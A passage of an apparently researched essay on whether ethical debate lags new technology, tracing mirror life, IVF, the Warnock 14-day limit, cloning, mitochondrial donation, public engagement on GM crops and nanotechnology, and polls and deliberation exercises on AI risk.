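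The first author, Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell until the risks became clear. As in 1974, scientists gave up their own research, but this time they did so at the idea stage, before any company had a product to defend. They also published a technical report of about 300 pages so that others could check the argument. Publishing it raised the worry that they were advertising a weapon.

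Two months later about 300 people met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary conference, "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology". Hurlbut (2025) had written beforehand in *Taking responsibility* that the lasting legacy of 1975 was an approach to scientific self-regulation rather than any particular rule. The organisers had plainly listened to the critics, and invited social scientists, ethicists and others from outside biology. The themes included biological weapons, organisms released beyond containment, and artificial intelligence. The agenda was too broad for a single vote at the end, so groups of participants wrote separate appeals, one of which opposed the creation of mirror life.

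Scientists discussed the warning at conferences in Paris and Manchester during 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Few people have defended building a mirror bacterium. The dispute is now about the steps towards one, above all making a mirror-image version of the ribosome, the machine that cells use to make proteins. A mirror ribosome could make mirror-image drugs that the body breaks down slowly, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to a mirror cell. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist who makes mirror-image molecules, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that a whole mirror organism is still a very distant prospect and that broad restrictions would sacrifice useful research.

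Researchers would give up much more by stopping at the ribosome than by promising never to make a bacterium, which they could not make anyway. The ban on germline editing was also uncontroversial when nobody knew how to do it.

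## IVF and cloning: years of early debate, rules after the first birth

He Jiankui could edit human embryos only because scientists had learned half a century earlier to fertilise human eggs outside the body. To perform in vitro fertilisation (IVF), doctors take eggs from a woman's ovaries, mix them with sperm in a dish, and put a resulting embryo into her womb. In February 1969, the Cambridge physiologist Robert Edwards and two colleagues published the first convincing evidence of human fertilisation in a dish. One of the colleagues was Patrick Steptoe, a gynaecologist in Oldham, near Manchester. The first IVF baby, Louise Brown, was born in Oldham on 25 July 1978. Britain had no law on IVF until 1990.

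Scientists, lawyers and theologians had been arguing about IVF for most of the decade before the birth, and Edwards was one of the people who most wanted that debate. Looking only at the last two dates above would therefore give the false impression that the debate lagged twelve years behind the technology.

### Edwards asks for a public debate

The 1969 paper reported signs of fertilisation in 18 of 56 eggs, and only two of those 18 looked entirely normal. Reporters still tried to force their way up the stairs to the laboratory. Johnson (2011), in *Robert Edwards*, writes that Edwards could have kept quiet and let the press speculate, but chose to argue his case in public. Johnson was one of Edwards's first two research students and is sympathetic to him.

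In 1971 Edwards and David Sharpe, an American lawyer, published a paper in *Nature* on the benefits and risks of IVF, its legal and ethical problems, and the ways governments might regulate it. They wrote that scientists might have to "stir up public opinion, even lobby for laws before legislatures", even when this went against their immediate interests. At a meeting in Washington that year, James Watson, who would later vote against the Asilomar statement, told Edwards that he could continue his work only if he accepted the need for infanticide, because there would be many mistakes.

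The ethicist LeRoy Walters found that Watson's worry, possible harm to the child, came up most often in the ethical literature, followed by the moral status of the embryo. His ranking appeared in a paper for the Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979), a report to the US health department.

The early debate seems to have been mainly among specialists, with bursts of press coverage. Johnson writes that, with few exceptions, the British establishment would not discuss the ethics seriously until IVF had worked. According to BBVA OpenMind's *Ethics and Embryology*, few people had even heard of the technique before 1978. That is a recollection rather than a measurement, and newspaper readers could certainly have heard of it in 1969.

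### Why the Medical Research Council refused

In February 1971 Edwards and Steptoe applied for long-term support from the Medical Research Council (MRC), then the main funder of British medical research. The MRC turned them down two months later. In *Why the Medical Research Council refused Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe support*, Johnson, Franklin and colleagues (2010) reconstructed the decision from the archives and found reasons for it beyond hostility to test-tube babies.

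The MRC had at first invited both men to join its new research centre in Harrow, but they preferred to apply for a grant at Cambridge, which meant competing with other applicants. Cambridge had no academic department of obstetrics and gynaecology, and some referees worried about treating patients so far from proper hospital support. Referees also feared that IVF might produce babies with severe abnormalities, and wanted experiments on other primates first. Nearly all of them thought it more important to limit births than to help infertile couples, as government policy did at the time. They did not see infertility as a condition that needed treatment, so they judged the proposal by the safety standard for experiments on people.

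In a summary for the Progress Educational Trust, a British charity, the historians note that only one referee raised the moral status of the embryo. That question would dominate debate in Parliament in the 1980s.

Several referees disliked the publicity. One wrote that it had antagonised many of Edwards's colleagues, and doubted that "an ill-informed general public is capable of evaluating the work". Edwards's attempt to start a debate early was one reason he lost his grant. Researchers who see a colleague punished for talking to the public have a reason to wait until they have a success to announce. None of the usual theories of lag includes this obvious cause of delay.

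The work continued despite the refusal. *IVF*, an article about the women who helped to develop the technique, identifies the main private donor as Lillian Lincoln Howell, a Californian heiress who gave at least $95,000 between 1969 and 1978. A public funder has little power to stop research that one rich person can afford to fund. For seven years Edwards and his assistant Jean Purdy travelled between Cambridge and a cottage hospital near Oldham, a twelve-hour round trip. The MRC changed its policy in 1978–79, after two healthy births from seven pregnancies, which the historians call surprisingly thin evidence.

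Johnson and colleagues conclude that the story contradicts the cliché that science races ahead of society. That is true of the ethical discussion, which began well before first use, but less clearly true of institutions. The MRC decided early whether to fund the work, but nobody in government decided whether it should go ahead or under what rules.

### Two polls that do not make a before and after

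Ronald Bailey, in a column on Edwards's 2010 Nobel Prize, writes that after Louise Brown's birth revulsion "swiftly gave way to approval". He cites a 1969 Harris poll as evidence of the revulsion. People usually cite a Gallup survey from the week after the birth made headlines as evidence of the approval. Kiefer (2003), in *Gallup Brain*, describes that survey as interviews with 2,684 American adults. The Ethics Advisory Board reprinted Gallup's questions, along with a separate Harris survey of 1,501 American women conducted at almost the same time.

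| Poll | What interviewers asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harris, 1969 | Whether producing test-tube babies was "against God's will" | A majority believed it was |
| Gallup, 4–7 August 1978 | Whether people had "heard or read about the baby born in England" from an egg fertilised outside her mother's body | Yes 93% |
| Gallup, 4–7 August 1978 | Some oppose the operation as "not natural", others favour it because "it would allow a husband and wife to have a child" when they otherwise could not. "Which point of view comes closer to your own?" | Favour 60%, oppose 27%, no opinion 13% |
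| Gallup, 4–7 August 1978 | Whether people who were married, wanted a child and could not have one would "be willing to undergo this procedure" | Yes 53%, no 36% |
| Harris, 4–6 August 1978, women only | Whether they approved of the procedure | Approve 52%, disapprove 24%, unsure 24% |
| Harris, 4–6 August 1978, women only | Whether it should be available to married couples who could not otherwise have children | Yes 85% |
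| Harris, 4–6 August 1978, women only | Whether to prohibit it until further tests had shown its effect on birth defects | Prohibit for now 63%, make available now 24% |

Kiefer gives the share opposed as 28%, but Gallup's original table has 27%, and the original figures add up to 100.

The 1969 and 1978 figures measure different things. Bailey quotes only the phrase about God's will, not the full question, and a person can think something is against God's will without wanting to deny it to a childless couple. Gallup's question gave one reason to oppose IVF, that the operation was unnatural, and described a sympathetic married couple on the other side. People in 1969 also had to imagine a test-tube baby, and some probably pictured rows of bottles in a hatchery, whereas by August 1978 they had seen photographs of an ordinary little girl. Attitudes to sex, contraception and abortion also changed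 a great deal in those nine years, so some people may have come to accept IVF before the birth.

Support in the August surveys varied widely with the wording of the question. Among women whom Harris interviewed over a single weekend, 24% supported immediate use of IVF, 52% approved of it in general, and 85% supported making it available to infertile married couples. The change from a majority against in 1969 to a majority in favour in 1978 could therefore be due partly to differences in the questions.

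*Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* (Kovacs, Morgan and colleagues, 2003) reports 14 Australian surveys that asked the same question about IVF. Approval of IVF for infertile married couples was 77% in 1981, fell by 8 points the next year, and reached 86% in 2001. The series began after Australia's first IVF births, so it cannot show how the first birth affected opinion, but it shows that approval lasted once people had lived with the technique.

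The birth probably won people over, because a healthy baby was direct evidence about the danger ethicists had discussed most. In August 1978, most of the women who still disapproved said that IVF was unnatural or gave moral or religious reasons, and one birth could not settle those objections. Without a poll from just before the birth, it is impossible to say how many people changed their minds.

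Gallup also tested understanding. Of those who had heard of the baby, 42% could correctly explain how doctors had done it, or about 39% of all adults. Among people who could explain it, 75% were in favour, against 53% of the rest. Gallup concluded that understanding was a key to these attitudes. That may be right, but education could account for both the knowledge and the approval, since 74% of people with a college education were in favour, against 30% of those who had not gone beyond grade school.

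### How the Warnock committee chose fourteen days

In 1982 the British government asked Mary Warnock, an Oxford philosopher, to chair a committee of inquiry. Warnock recalls in *Moral Thinking and Government Policy* that the government was responding to growing public concern and wanted advice on the policies and safeguards that fertility treatment and embryo research needed. The sixteen members agreed about IVF itself but disagreed about whether scientists should experiment on embryos.

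In *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report*, Franklin (2019) used newly opened files to trace the Warnock committee's reasoning. The committee spent the whole of 9 November 1983 on embryo research, starting with a count of letters. Eight people had written in favour of IVF, 123 against IVF or surrogacy, and 284 against experiments on embryos. Opponents outnumbered supporters by about fifty to one, although polls in America and Australia had found large majorities in favour of IVF. The letter writers were not a random sample, and anti-abortion organisations were campaigning hard on the subject.

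The committee asked how much protection an embryo should have. It had already agreed not to try to settle when life begins, which it regarded as a matter of belief as much as science. Anne McLaren, the committee's senior biologist, explained the stages of development. Most cells in a very early embryo form the placenta and membranes, and only a small group becomes the fetus. At about two weeks, a line called the primitive streak appears in that group. Until then the embryo may still split into identical twins, or fail to form a fetus at all, so it is hard to call it one particular individual.

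Warnock thought a biological stage alone would make a bad law, because another scientist might find a different stage that seemed more important, or someone might claim that an embryo was developing slowly. But anybody could count days. In December the members settled on 14 days after fertilisation, with a reference to the primitive streak.

Jenny Croft, the committee's secretary, later called the justification "a bit tortuous", since there is no point at which an embryo suddenly becomes special. Croft was probably right, but the committee needed a limit that people with different beliefs could accept. *Regulating embryo models in the UK* argues that having some boundary mattered more to Warnock's committee than having exactly the right one. Even then, seven of the sixteen members dissented from some part of the recommendations on embryo research.

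The report came out in 1984 to a hostile reception in Parliament. In 1985 MPs voted by 238 to 66 for a bill that would have stopped embryo research, and it failed only because its opponents used up the time for debate. The MRC and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists then set up a voluntary licensing body. Supporters of research also organised, and stressed that it could help families avoid serious inherited diseases. In April 1990 the Commons voted by 364 to 193 to allow embryo research. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of that year created a licensing authority and made it a crime to keep a human embryo growing in the laboratory beyond 14 days.

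In 1983 no scientist could keep a human embryo alive for 14 days, so researchers gave up very little by accepting that limit. Parliament made it law while it still restricted little research. In 2016, two teams grew human embryos for 12 to 13 days, then stopped to stay within the limit.

Writers disagree about whether the public had a proper part in setting the 14-day limit. *A 14-day limit for bioethics* defends the limit as a compromise but says the committee reached it "behind closed doors". *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* suggests that the limit has lasted because the process was deliberative and transparent, and notes that the American board of 1979 held eleven hearings in nine cities. That board also accepted research up to 14 days, but the US health department never acted on its report, the board lost its funding in 1980, and American IVF developed in private clinics without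 a national law like Britain's. The British committee met in private, yet its work led to a law. The six years of public argument after the Warnock report, and the need for Parliament to vote at the end of them, probably did more for the limit than how the committee held its meetings.

### Dolly and the ninety-day report

In February 1997 the public learned of Dolly, a sheep that scientists near Edinburgh had cloned from an adult. They had taken the nucleus, which holds most of a cell's DNA, from an udder cell and put it into an egg whose own nucleus they had removed. President Clinton gave the National Bioethics Advisory Commission 90 days to report on what this meant for people.

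The commission could draw on earlier work, since ethicists had written about cloning since the 1960s and Walters had listed it among the future issues in 1979. In June its members concluded that nobody should try to create a child by cloning for the time being, chiefly because it was unsafe. The Scottish team had needed 277 reconstructed eggs to produce one lamb. The members agreed quickly on safety, as participants had at Asilomar, but could not agree on the deeper objections. They recommended a ban that would expire after three to five years and a longer national discussion of those objections.

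Congress never passed the ban. In Britain, a court ruled in November 2001 that the 1990 Act did not cover embryos made by cloning, and Parliament responded by outlawing reproductive cloning less than three weeks later. By then Britain had a regulator with a decade of experience, and there was very little disagreement about cloned babies.

Public opinion on cloning was similar to opinion on IVF in 1969, and if anything more hostile. CNN/Time's *America* (1997), a poll from the week after the news of Dolly, found that 93% of Americans called human cloning a bad idea. It also found that 74% said it was against God's will, up from 63% in Time's *Cloning*, a 1993 report on an earlier scare. Five years after Dolly, only 8% favoured cloning that would lead to a birth, according to Gallup's *Americans View Brave New World Cloning*.

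Louise Brown's birth seems to have changed people's minds about IVF, but a healthy cloned baby might not do the same for cloning. IVF let infertile couples have a child of their own, whereas cloning would offer most people nothing they wanted. Nobody is known to have cloned a human baby, so it is unclear whether the hostility of 1997 would outlast a successful birth.

### Mitochondrial donation, where the rules came first

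Mitochondria supply most of a cell's energy and have their own small set of genes, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in those genes can cause severe and sometimes fatal disease. In mitochondrial donation, doctors move the parents' nuclear DNA into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria. The child then has DNA from three people, though well under 1% comes from the donor.

Parliament gave ministers the power to permit mitochondrial donation in 2008, before anyone could offer it safely. Expert panels reviewed the evidence, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics reported on the ethics in 2012, and the fertility regulator ran a public consultation. MPs approved the regulations in February 2015 by 382 to 128. The regulator licensed the first clinic, in Newcastle, in 2017. In July 2025, doctors there reported that eight babies had been born, all healthy at birth and with little or no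 sign of the faulty genes.

On timing, this is about as clear a counterexample to the lag claim as one country could provide, but it did not control what happened elsewhere. The first reported birth from the technique was in 2016, after a doctor from New York carried out part of the treatment in Mexico, which had no rules against it.

Britain's early rules on newer techniques also depended on the regulator it had created late for IVF. *How the conversation around IVF has changed over 50 years* (Franklin, 2020) quotes Sheila Jasanoff, the critic of the "law lag", and Ingrid Metzler, who credit the British regulator with approving a series of controversial practices, including mitochondrial donation, without the uproar seen in Germany and the United States. They think extensive public consultation may be the reason. But officials could consult the public about mitochondrial donation in 2012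 because Parliament had created a regulator in 1990, twelve years late if counted from the first IVF birth.

### When late rules are good enough

People who judged IVF in advance, including experts, predicted poorly what followed. The MRC's referees expected abnormal babies and saw little need for the treatment, but within eight years the MRC was funding research on it. If Congress had banned IVF because most Americans in 1969 thought it was against God's will, the ban might have kept many people from having children.

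Some early fears were right, though. In 1978 Time reported that the British politician Leo Abse expected people to choose embryos for eye colour and IQ. A few American companies now offer to rank embryos by predicted intelligence, which British clinics are not allowed to do. The early debate paid little attention to twins and triplets, which became the main health risk of IVF because clinics transferred several embryos at once. More than a quarter of British IVF births in the 1990s were multiple births. The regulator pressed clinics to transfer fewer embryos, and by 2019 the share had fallen to about 6%.

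Late correction worked for IVF because the harm was limited and the practice was reversible. Each treatment affected one family, doctors could count the results, and clinics could change their methods the following month, though this could not undo the injury to a child already born too early because of a multiple pregnancy. Someone who believes that an embryo is a person would not accept that the harm was limited. On that view, the loss of roughly 200 embryos before Edwards and Steptoe's first success was already a grave and permanent harm, and twelve years was far too long to go without a law.

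People who warn of existential risk from advanced AI think neither condition would hold. They expect the harm to reach everyone, including people who never used the system, and to leave nobody able to change the rules afterwards. Both conditions may still hold for AI's ordinary harms, and for those the IVF record is a fair reason to think that late rules can help a good deal.

A good first result with AI may mean less than it did with IVF in 1978. Doctors used much the same method for the next IVF babies as for Louise Brown, so her health was evidence about theirs. AI developers keep replacing their systems with more capable ones, so a harmless model is weaker evidence about the safety of a successor with new abilities. People seem to have judged IVF by how the early cases turned out. If they judged AI the same way, they could become less worried while the danger was growing.

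## Programmes that tried to engage the public before a technology arrived

Robert Edwards tried almost single-handedly to start a public debate about IVF, and this was one reason he was denied a grant. From the 1980s, some governments began to organise public debates about new technologies. Specialists came to call this upstream engagement, which means involving the public while research is under way, before products exist. Pidgeon (2004), in *Perceptions and Public Policy*, describes it as discussion among the affected parties "in advance of significant applications or controversy". The organisers of these programmes were trying to bring the debate forward, so their results are direct evidence of whether that is possible.

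### Danish consensus conferences

Denmark created a Board of Technology in the mid-1980s to study what new technologies would mean for Danish society. The board invented the consensus conference, which gives ordinary citizens a role that parliamentary committees usually have. *The Danish Consensus Conference* describes the usual format, in which 12 to 16 people spend two weekends preparing and then question experts, interest groups and policymakers at a public conference. At the end they write a statement that all of them can accept.

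The board held these conferences several months before parliament had to deal with the subject, according to the encyclopedia article *Consensus Conferences*. This is a sensible way to decide when to hold a debate, because the organisers could work back from the date of a decision instead of guessing when a technology would arrive. The first conference, in 1987, dealt with gene technology in industry and agriculture, and parliament afterwards decided not to fund work on animals in a gene technology research programme. That order of events suggests the conference influenced the decision but doesn't prove it. Joss (1998), in *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, surveyed and interviewed members of parliament and concluded that the conferences should assist the usual decision-making process, not replace it.

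The board ran more than 20 conferences before the government dissolved it in 2011, according to Participedia, an online archive of public participation projects. Each conference had 16 participants, so a few hundred Danes took part over 24 years.

Britain tried a consensus conference in November 1994, on the genetic engineering of plants. Open University's *Consensus conferences* lists a road sweeper, an airline pilot and a sixth-form student among the 16 panel members. The technology had not yet attracted much attention from the British press, so this was an attempt at early debate. It did nothing noticeable to prevent the fight over GM crops a few years later. The panel had no clear connection to any government decision, and few people outside it had a reason to pay attention.

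### GM Nation?

In 2003 the British government had to decide whether farmers could grow GM crops commercially. On the advice of a commission, it paid for a six-week national debate called GM Nation?, alongside a scientific review and an economic study. This was late for upstream engagement, since British shops had sold GM tomato paste in the mid-1990s, but no farmer in Britain was yet growing GM crops for sale.

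Anyone could come to the meetings or fill in a questionnaire. *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005), written by the official evaluators, reports an estimate that 20,000 people, or about one Briton in 3,000, attended more than 600 meetings. The organisers expected volunteers to have strong opinions, so they also recruited 77 people with no previous involvement in the subject. They met in small groups, spent two weeks reading whatever they liked and keeping diaries, and then met again. Immediately after the debate, the polling company MORI interviewed a sample of the whole public for the evaluators.

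| Who | How they came to take part | What they thought |
|---|---|---|
| People who returned the 36,553 questionnaires | They volunteered | 86% did not want to eat GM food, and just over half never wanted GM crops grown in Britain |
| 77 members of the small groups | Organisers recruited a cross-section of the public | Unsure at first and more worried after two weeks, but in favour of delay over a permanent ban |
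| 1,363 people in the national survey | MORI interviewed them at home | 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% did neither |

The 86% comes from Just Food, a trade news site, and the national figures from Ipsos' *GM Food*. The questions differed, so the rows are not strictly comparable. But the evaluators' survey also used the organisers' attitude questions, and Rowe and colleagues concluded that the volunteers were more hostile to GM food than the public was. Coghlan (2003), in *UK public strongly rejects GM foods*, reports that observers at the meetings counted five opponents for every supporter or neutral person. Some participants complained that they had come to debate and found no one on the other side.

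The debate's steering board emphasised how the views of the 77 participants changed over two weeks. They became readier to accept that GM technology might produce medicines or help poor countries, but more worried about all the risks that people usually raise. The board took this as a sign that attitudes to GM harden as people learn more about it. The evidence for this is weak because there was no comparison group and, as the board admitted in its report, most of the 77 had relied on second-hand accounts of research, often from interested parties, without checking them.

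National opposition to GM food fell, while it hardened among the 77. In MORI's surveys, it dropped from 56% in February 2003 to 46% in late June and 36% after the debate. Support stayed at 13% or 14%, and most of the former opponents seem to have moved to having no view. It is hard to say whether GM Nation? contributed to this. The share of people interviewed about GM food who agreed that they were well informed about it barely changed, from 18% in 2002 to 19% just after the debate.

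Rowe and colleagues found that participants enjoyed the meetings and thought the organisers ran them fairly and competently. The evaluators criticised the debate because its participants were unrepresentative, it had too little time and money, and nobody had settled its purpose early enough. They received a list of objectives only after the first workshop, and several of the objectives were impossible to measure, including "widespread awareness" of the debate among the British population. They judged that the debate had a minor influence on policy.

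In March 2004 the government, which had sponsored the debate, approved one variety of GM maize in principle, with conditions, and opposed the growing of GM beet and oilseed rape (Hansard, 2004). Margaret Beckett, the minister responsible, based these decisions on field trials of the crops' effects on wildlife. When an opposition MP asked what the point of the debate had been, she replied that it was meant to explore the range of public concerns, not to serve as a referendum. By the end of the month Bayer, the only company with permission to grow the maize, had given up on it, citing the government's constraints (Times Higher Education, *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK*). The opponents got roughly what they wanted, but through the field trials and Bayer's withdrawal rather than by persuading the minister in the debate.

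Many of the thousands of participants in GM Nation? had suspected from the start that the government would ignore them, and nobody had promised to do anything in particular with their conclusions. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1976, by contrast, eight residents with a clear question and a council waiting for the answer shaped a law within months.

### Nanotechnology, the fullest trial

Nanotechnology is the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre, where familiar substances can behave differently. Its funders had watched the GM conflict and did not want another. In December 2003, when most of the technology was still in laboratories, the United States adopted the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act. The Act required the national research programme to include public input through regular discussions, such as citizens' panels, consensus conferences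 and educational events.

In Britain, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering recommended something similar in 2004. According to Pidgeon's summary of their research, only 19% of Britons could offer any definition of nanotechnology at the time. Workshop participants were enthusiastic about the possible benefits but asked who would ultimately control the technology and whether those people could be trusted.

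American researchers did hold the discussions. The largest, in March 2008, brought together 74 people at six sites for a partly online version of the consensus conference. The government also paid for exhibits and events at science museums, which reached far more people.

Each year from 2006, the polling firm Peter D. Hart Research asked about 1,000 American adults how much they had heard about nanotechnology. In 2006, 30% had heard a lot or some, according to the Wilson Center's *Public Awareness of Nano Grows*. Hart's report for 2007 put the figure at 27%, and another 42% had heard nothing. In 2008 almost half had heard nothing (Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotech and Synbio* (2008)). In 2009 the share who had heard a lot or some was back at 30%, although more than 1,000 products containing nanomaterials were on sale by then. Andrew Maynard, the science adviser to the project that commissioned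 the polls, said in Pew's *Nanotechnology and Synthetic Biology* (2009) that awareness had barely changed.

Differences of three or four points between two polls of this size can easily arise by chance. The share who had heard nothing rose from 42% in 2007 to almost half in 2008, which is probably too large a change to be chance, so awareness may really have dipped for a while. Awareness was no higher in 2009 than in 2006. In 2010 it reached one in three, the highest in the series but only slightly above the year before. The surveys could detect a large rise, as they did for synthetic biology, the design of new biological systems. The share of Americans who had heard a lot or some about it rose from 9% in 2008 to 22% in 2009.

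The programme did not make nanotechnology widely known to the public. Awareness might have been even lower without the engagement, but there is no way to observe what would have happened in the United States without the 2003 law. Nearly every American knew of the atomic bomb a year after Hiroshima, without the need for museum exhibits.

Defenders of the programme can point out that nanotechnology never caused a conflict like the one over GM crops. Engagement may have made researchers and regulators more careful, but it can hardly have calmed the public, since most people had heard of neither the technology nor the discussions. It seems more likely that nothing happened to upset people. The case is mixed evidence on whether ethical debate always comes after the technology. Organised debate about nanotechnology did begin early, which counts against the claim, but most of the public took no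 part in it.

### When the same information drives people apart

Early polls found that the few Americans who knew something about nanotechnology were much more likely to think its benefits outweighed its risks. Some commentators concluded that support would grow as awareness spread, an idea known as the familiarity hypothesis. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and colleagues tested it in *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009).

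Researchers ran an experiment on about 1,850 Americans, giving some no information about nanotechnology and others a balanced account of its possible risks and benefits. They also measured participants' values, including their attitudes to commerce and social inequality. About 80% had heard little or nothing of nanotechnology before the study, yet 90% already had an opinion on whether its risks outweighed its benefits, according to a research brief from Pew Charitable Trusts (2009).

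People who read the balanced information disagreed with one another more than people who did not read it. Readers with pro-commerce values tended to conclude that the benefits were greater, while readers with egalitarian or communitarian values, who were more inclined to blame industry for inequality and environmental damage, tended to conclude that the risks were greater. Kahan's explanation is that people give more weight to facts that fit their existing worldview. Different readers of the same page remember different parts of it, such as a sentence about new cancer treatments or one about toxic particles.

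The experiment also explained the earlier polls. People with pro-commerce values were more likely to have heard of nanotechnology because, as Kahan put it in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008), people who are keen on technology tend to learn about new technologies first. Learning about nanotechnology had not made these people favourable to it. It is the same mistake to poll the first people who hear about a technology, or about a danger, and assume that everybody else will come to share their views.

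The study is limited because participants read a short text alone and answered at once, with no chance to question an expert or hear from someone who disagreed. Growing disagreement is also not always a failure, since two people who agree only because neither has thought about a subject may find that they want different things once they have. But the result undermines the hope that balanced information alone will bring people together. A campaign could make everyone aware of a technology and leave them more divided over what to do about it, which would not help a legislator who needs a majority. Researchers have separately tested whether warnings about AI divide people in this way.

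### How little knowledge predicts

Many campaigns to educate the public rest on what critics call the deficit model, the belief that people resist a technology because they don't understand the science. If this were true, people who knew more science would be a good deal more favourable. Allum, Sturgis and colleagues (2008), in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*, tested this with 193 national surveys from 40 countries, spanning about fifteen years. Most of the surveys measured knowledge with true-or-false questions, such as whether ordinary tomatoes contain genes or whether lasers work by focusing sound waves. For each survey, they calculated how closely knowledge was associated with favourable attitudes among people of the same age, sex and education, and averaged the results.

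The average correlation between knowledge and attitude was 0.08, on a scale where zero means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. On average, someone who scored higher on the quiz than about 84% of people would be more favourable than about 53% of them, compared with 50% for someone with average knowledge.

The link between general scientific knowledge and attitudes varied by subject. It was about 0.14 for science in general, close to zero for GM food, and slightly negative for environmental science. Knowledge of biology and genetics predicted views on GM food better than general scientific knowledge did, though that link was only about 0.07 in the model. Knowing the relevant facts seems to matter more than general scientific literacy, but it still matters little. Some earlier studies that Allum and colleagues review found that well-informed people held stronger views, both for and against,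 which fits Kahan's result quite well.

The link between scientific knowledge and approval of science is weak but widespread. *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found it in all but one of 144 countries. None of these surveys can show that knowledge causes approval, and they measured approval of science, which is different from judging a particular danger correctly. People who campaign on AI risk often rely on their own deficit model, assuming that the public would be alarmed if it understood the risk. Nothing in this record suggests that knowledge has a strong effect on attitudes in either direction.

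### Asking the public about AI

Companies have run some of the largest exercises on AI. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. The sample roughly matched the adult population in age, sex, income and region. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements written by others and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

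Anthropic turned the statements with broad support into a set of principles, about half of which overlapped with the company's own, and trained an experimental model on them. That model did about as well on tests of language and mathematics as one trained on the company's principles, and showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes. Anthropic kept its own list, but in March 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the set it used for its Claude 3 models. This effect was small but traceable, which is more than GM Nation? achieved. But the exercise involved very little deliberation. Participants voted without hearing evidence from experts, and nobody asked them the same questions again, so there was no way to tell whether anyone had changed their mind.

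A deliberative poll measures how people's opinions change as they learn about and discuss a subject. A random sample answers a questionnaire, reads briefing material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts and answers the questionnaire again. Meta paid for one on chatbots in October 2023, with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, but did not commit to following the results. By the end, majorities in every country thought AI had had a positive effect, and most participants would accept chatbots that behaved like people as long as users knew they were talking to a chatbot.

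In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* put the provisions of a Colorado law on AI to 202 people from across the United States and another 52 from Colorado. The organisers compared participants' answers with those of control groups, which helps to separate the effect of the discussion from that of the month's news. Because a university ran the poll, no legislature was waiting for the result, and Colorado had postponed the law two months earlier. The law also concerns algorithms that help decide, for example, who gets a job or a loan, rather than systems that might escape human control.

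The Swiss example was closer to the Danish model. In November 2025 the EPFL AI Center, a university centre in Lausanne, assembled 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland. *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) sets out the 20 proposals they agreed on and reports a survey of 734 people from the region. The centre published the proposals in February 2026 but had no power to carry them out. The centre's summary, *AI, good servant, bad master*, describes people who used AI heavily but worried about cyberattacks, faked videos and privacy.

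Other bodies have recommended more of this. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) presented five designs for worldwide deliberation on AI, including a global assembly and regional panels that would send delegates to international summits. An Irish parliamentary committee has called for a citizens' assembly on AI (Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*). In spring 2026 the University of Edinburgh gathered 99 people for a day to discuss data and AI, but this was a "stakeholder assembly" (University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*). Pidgeon warned in 2004 against confusing stakeholders with the public, and the distinction still matters because the views of people who already have a stake in AI are poor evidence of what everyone else would say.

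Most of these exercises dealt with chatbots and algorithms that people were already using, so the debate about those systems came after they had arrived. The public could still have debated advanced AI before it arrived, but participants were mostly discussing other questions.

### The people in the room and everyone else

People who take part in a good programme learn from it and often enjoy it, and a small group with enough time can produce sensible recommendations on a subject that was new to its members. The evidence for any effect on people who did not take part is much weaker. Americans' awareness of nanotechnology was no higher in 2009 than in 2006, and the British public felt no better informed about GM food after a national debate on it.

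Defenders reply that these programmes were never meant to create mass awareness. They see a citizens' panel as a way to find out what the public would want if it had time to study a subject, and to inform the officials who have to decide. By this reasoning, criticising a consensus conference because most Danes missed it is like criticising a jury because most citizens were not in court.

That is a good defence of the smaller exercises, but organisers have often promised more. Participedia lists better public understanding of science among the central goals of consensus conferences, and GM Nation? had widespread awareness as an objective. The comparison with a jury is also weak because a judge acts on a jury's verdict, whereas governments and companies have mostly been free to ignore a panel's conclusions.

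Even a government that wanted to follow such a panel would find it difficult, because the process changes only the people who take part. If 40 well-briefed citizens decided that their country should slow the development of AI despite the drawbacks, ministers would know what an informed public might support. But they would still have to win the next election among people who had not spent those weekends learning about it.

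## What surveys show about public awareness of AI risk

Polls can reach people who never sit on a citizens' panel, and pollsters have asked Americans about AI repeatedly since 2022. Much of what these surveys seem to show depends on the question. In September 2026, 73% of Americans told one pollster they were concerned that AI might threaten human survival. Two months earlier, when another pollster asked people to name the country's most important problem, fewer than one in 200 mentioned computers or technology.

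### Naming AI without a prompt

The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* ("xrisk" is short for existential risk) reports the results of a series of surveys. Since December 2022, the non-profit has asked Americans, without suggesting answers, to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within the next 100 years. It counts people as aware if any of their three answers is AI or something similar, including "robots" and "computers" but not "technology". The share was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025, and 34% in the latest survey, published by the end of August 2026.

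Each survey had only 300 respondents, so luck in who happened to answer could explain some of the movement. The standard error measures this luck. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* people, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or 2.7 percentage points for 34% of 300 people and 2.5 points for 24%. The standard error of the difference between two surveys is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, here 3.7 points. The 10-point rise since December 2025 is therefore about 2.7 standard errors. If awareness had not changed, fewer than one in a hundred pairs of random samples would differ by that much. The 27-point rise since 2022 is almost nine standard errors, so luck cannot explain it.

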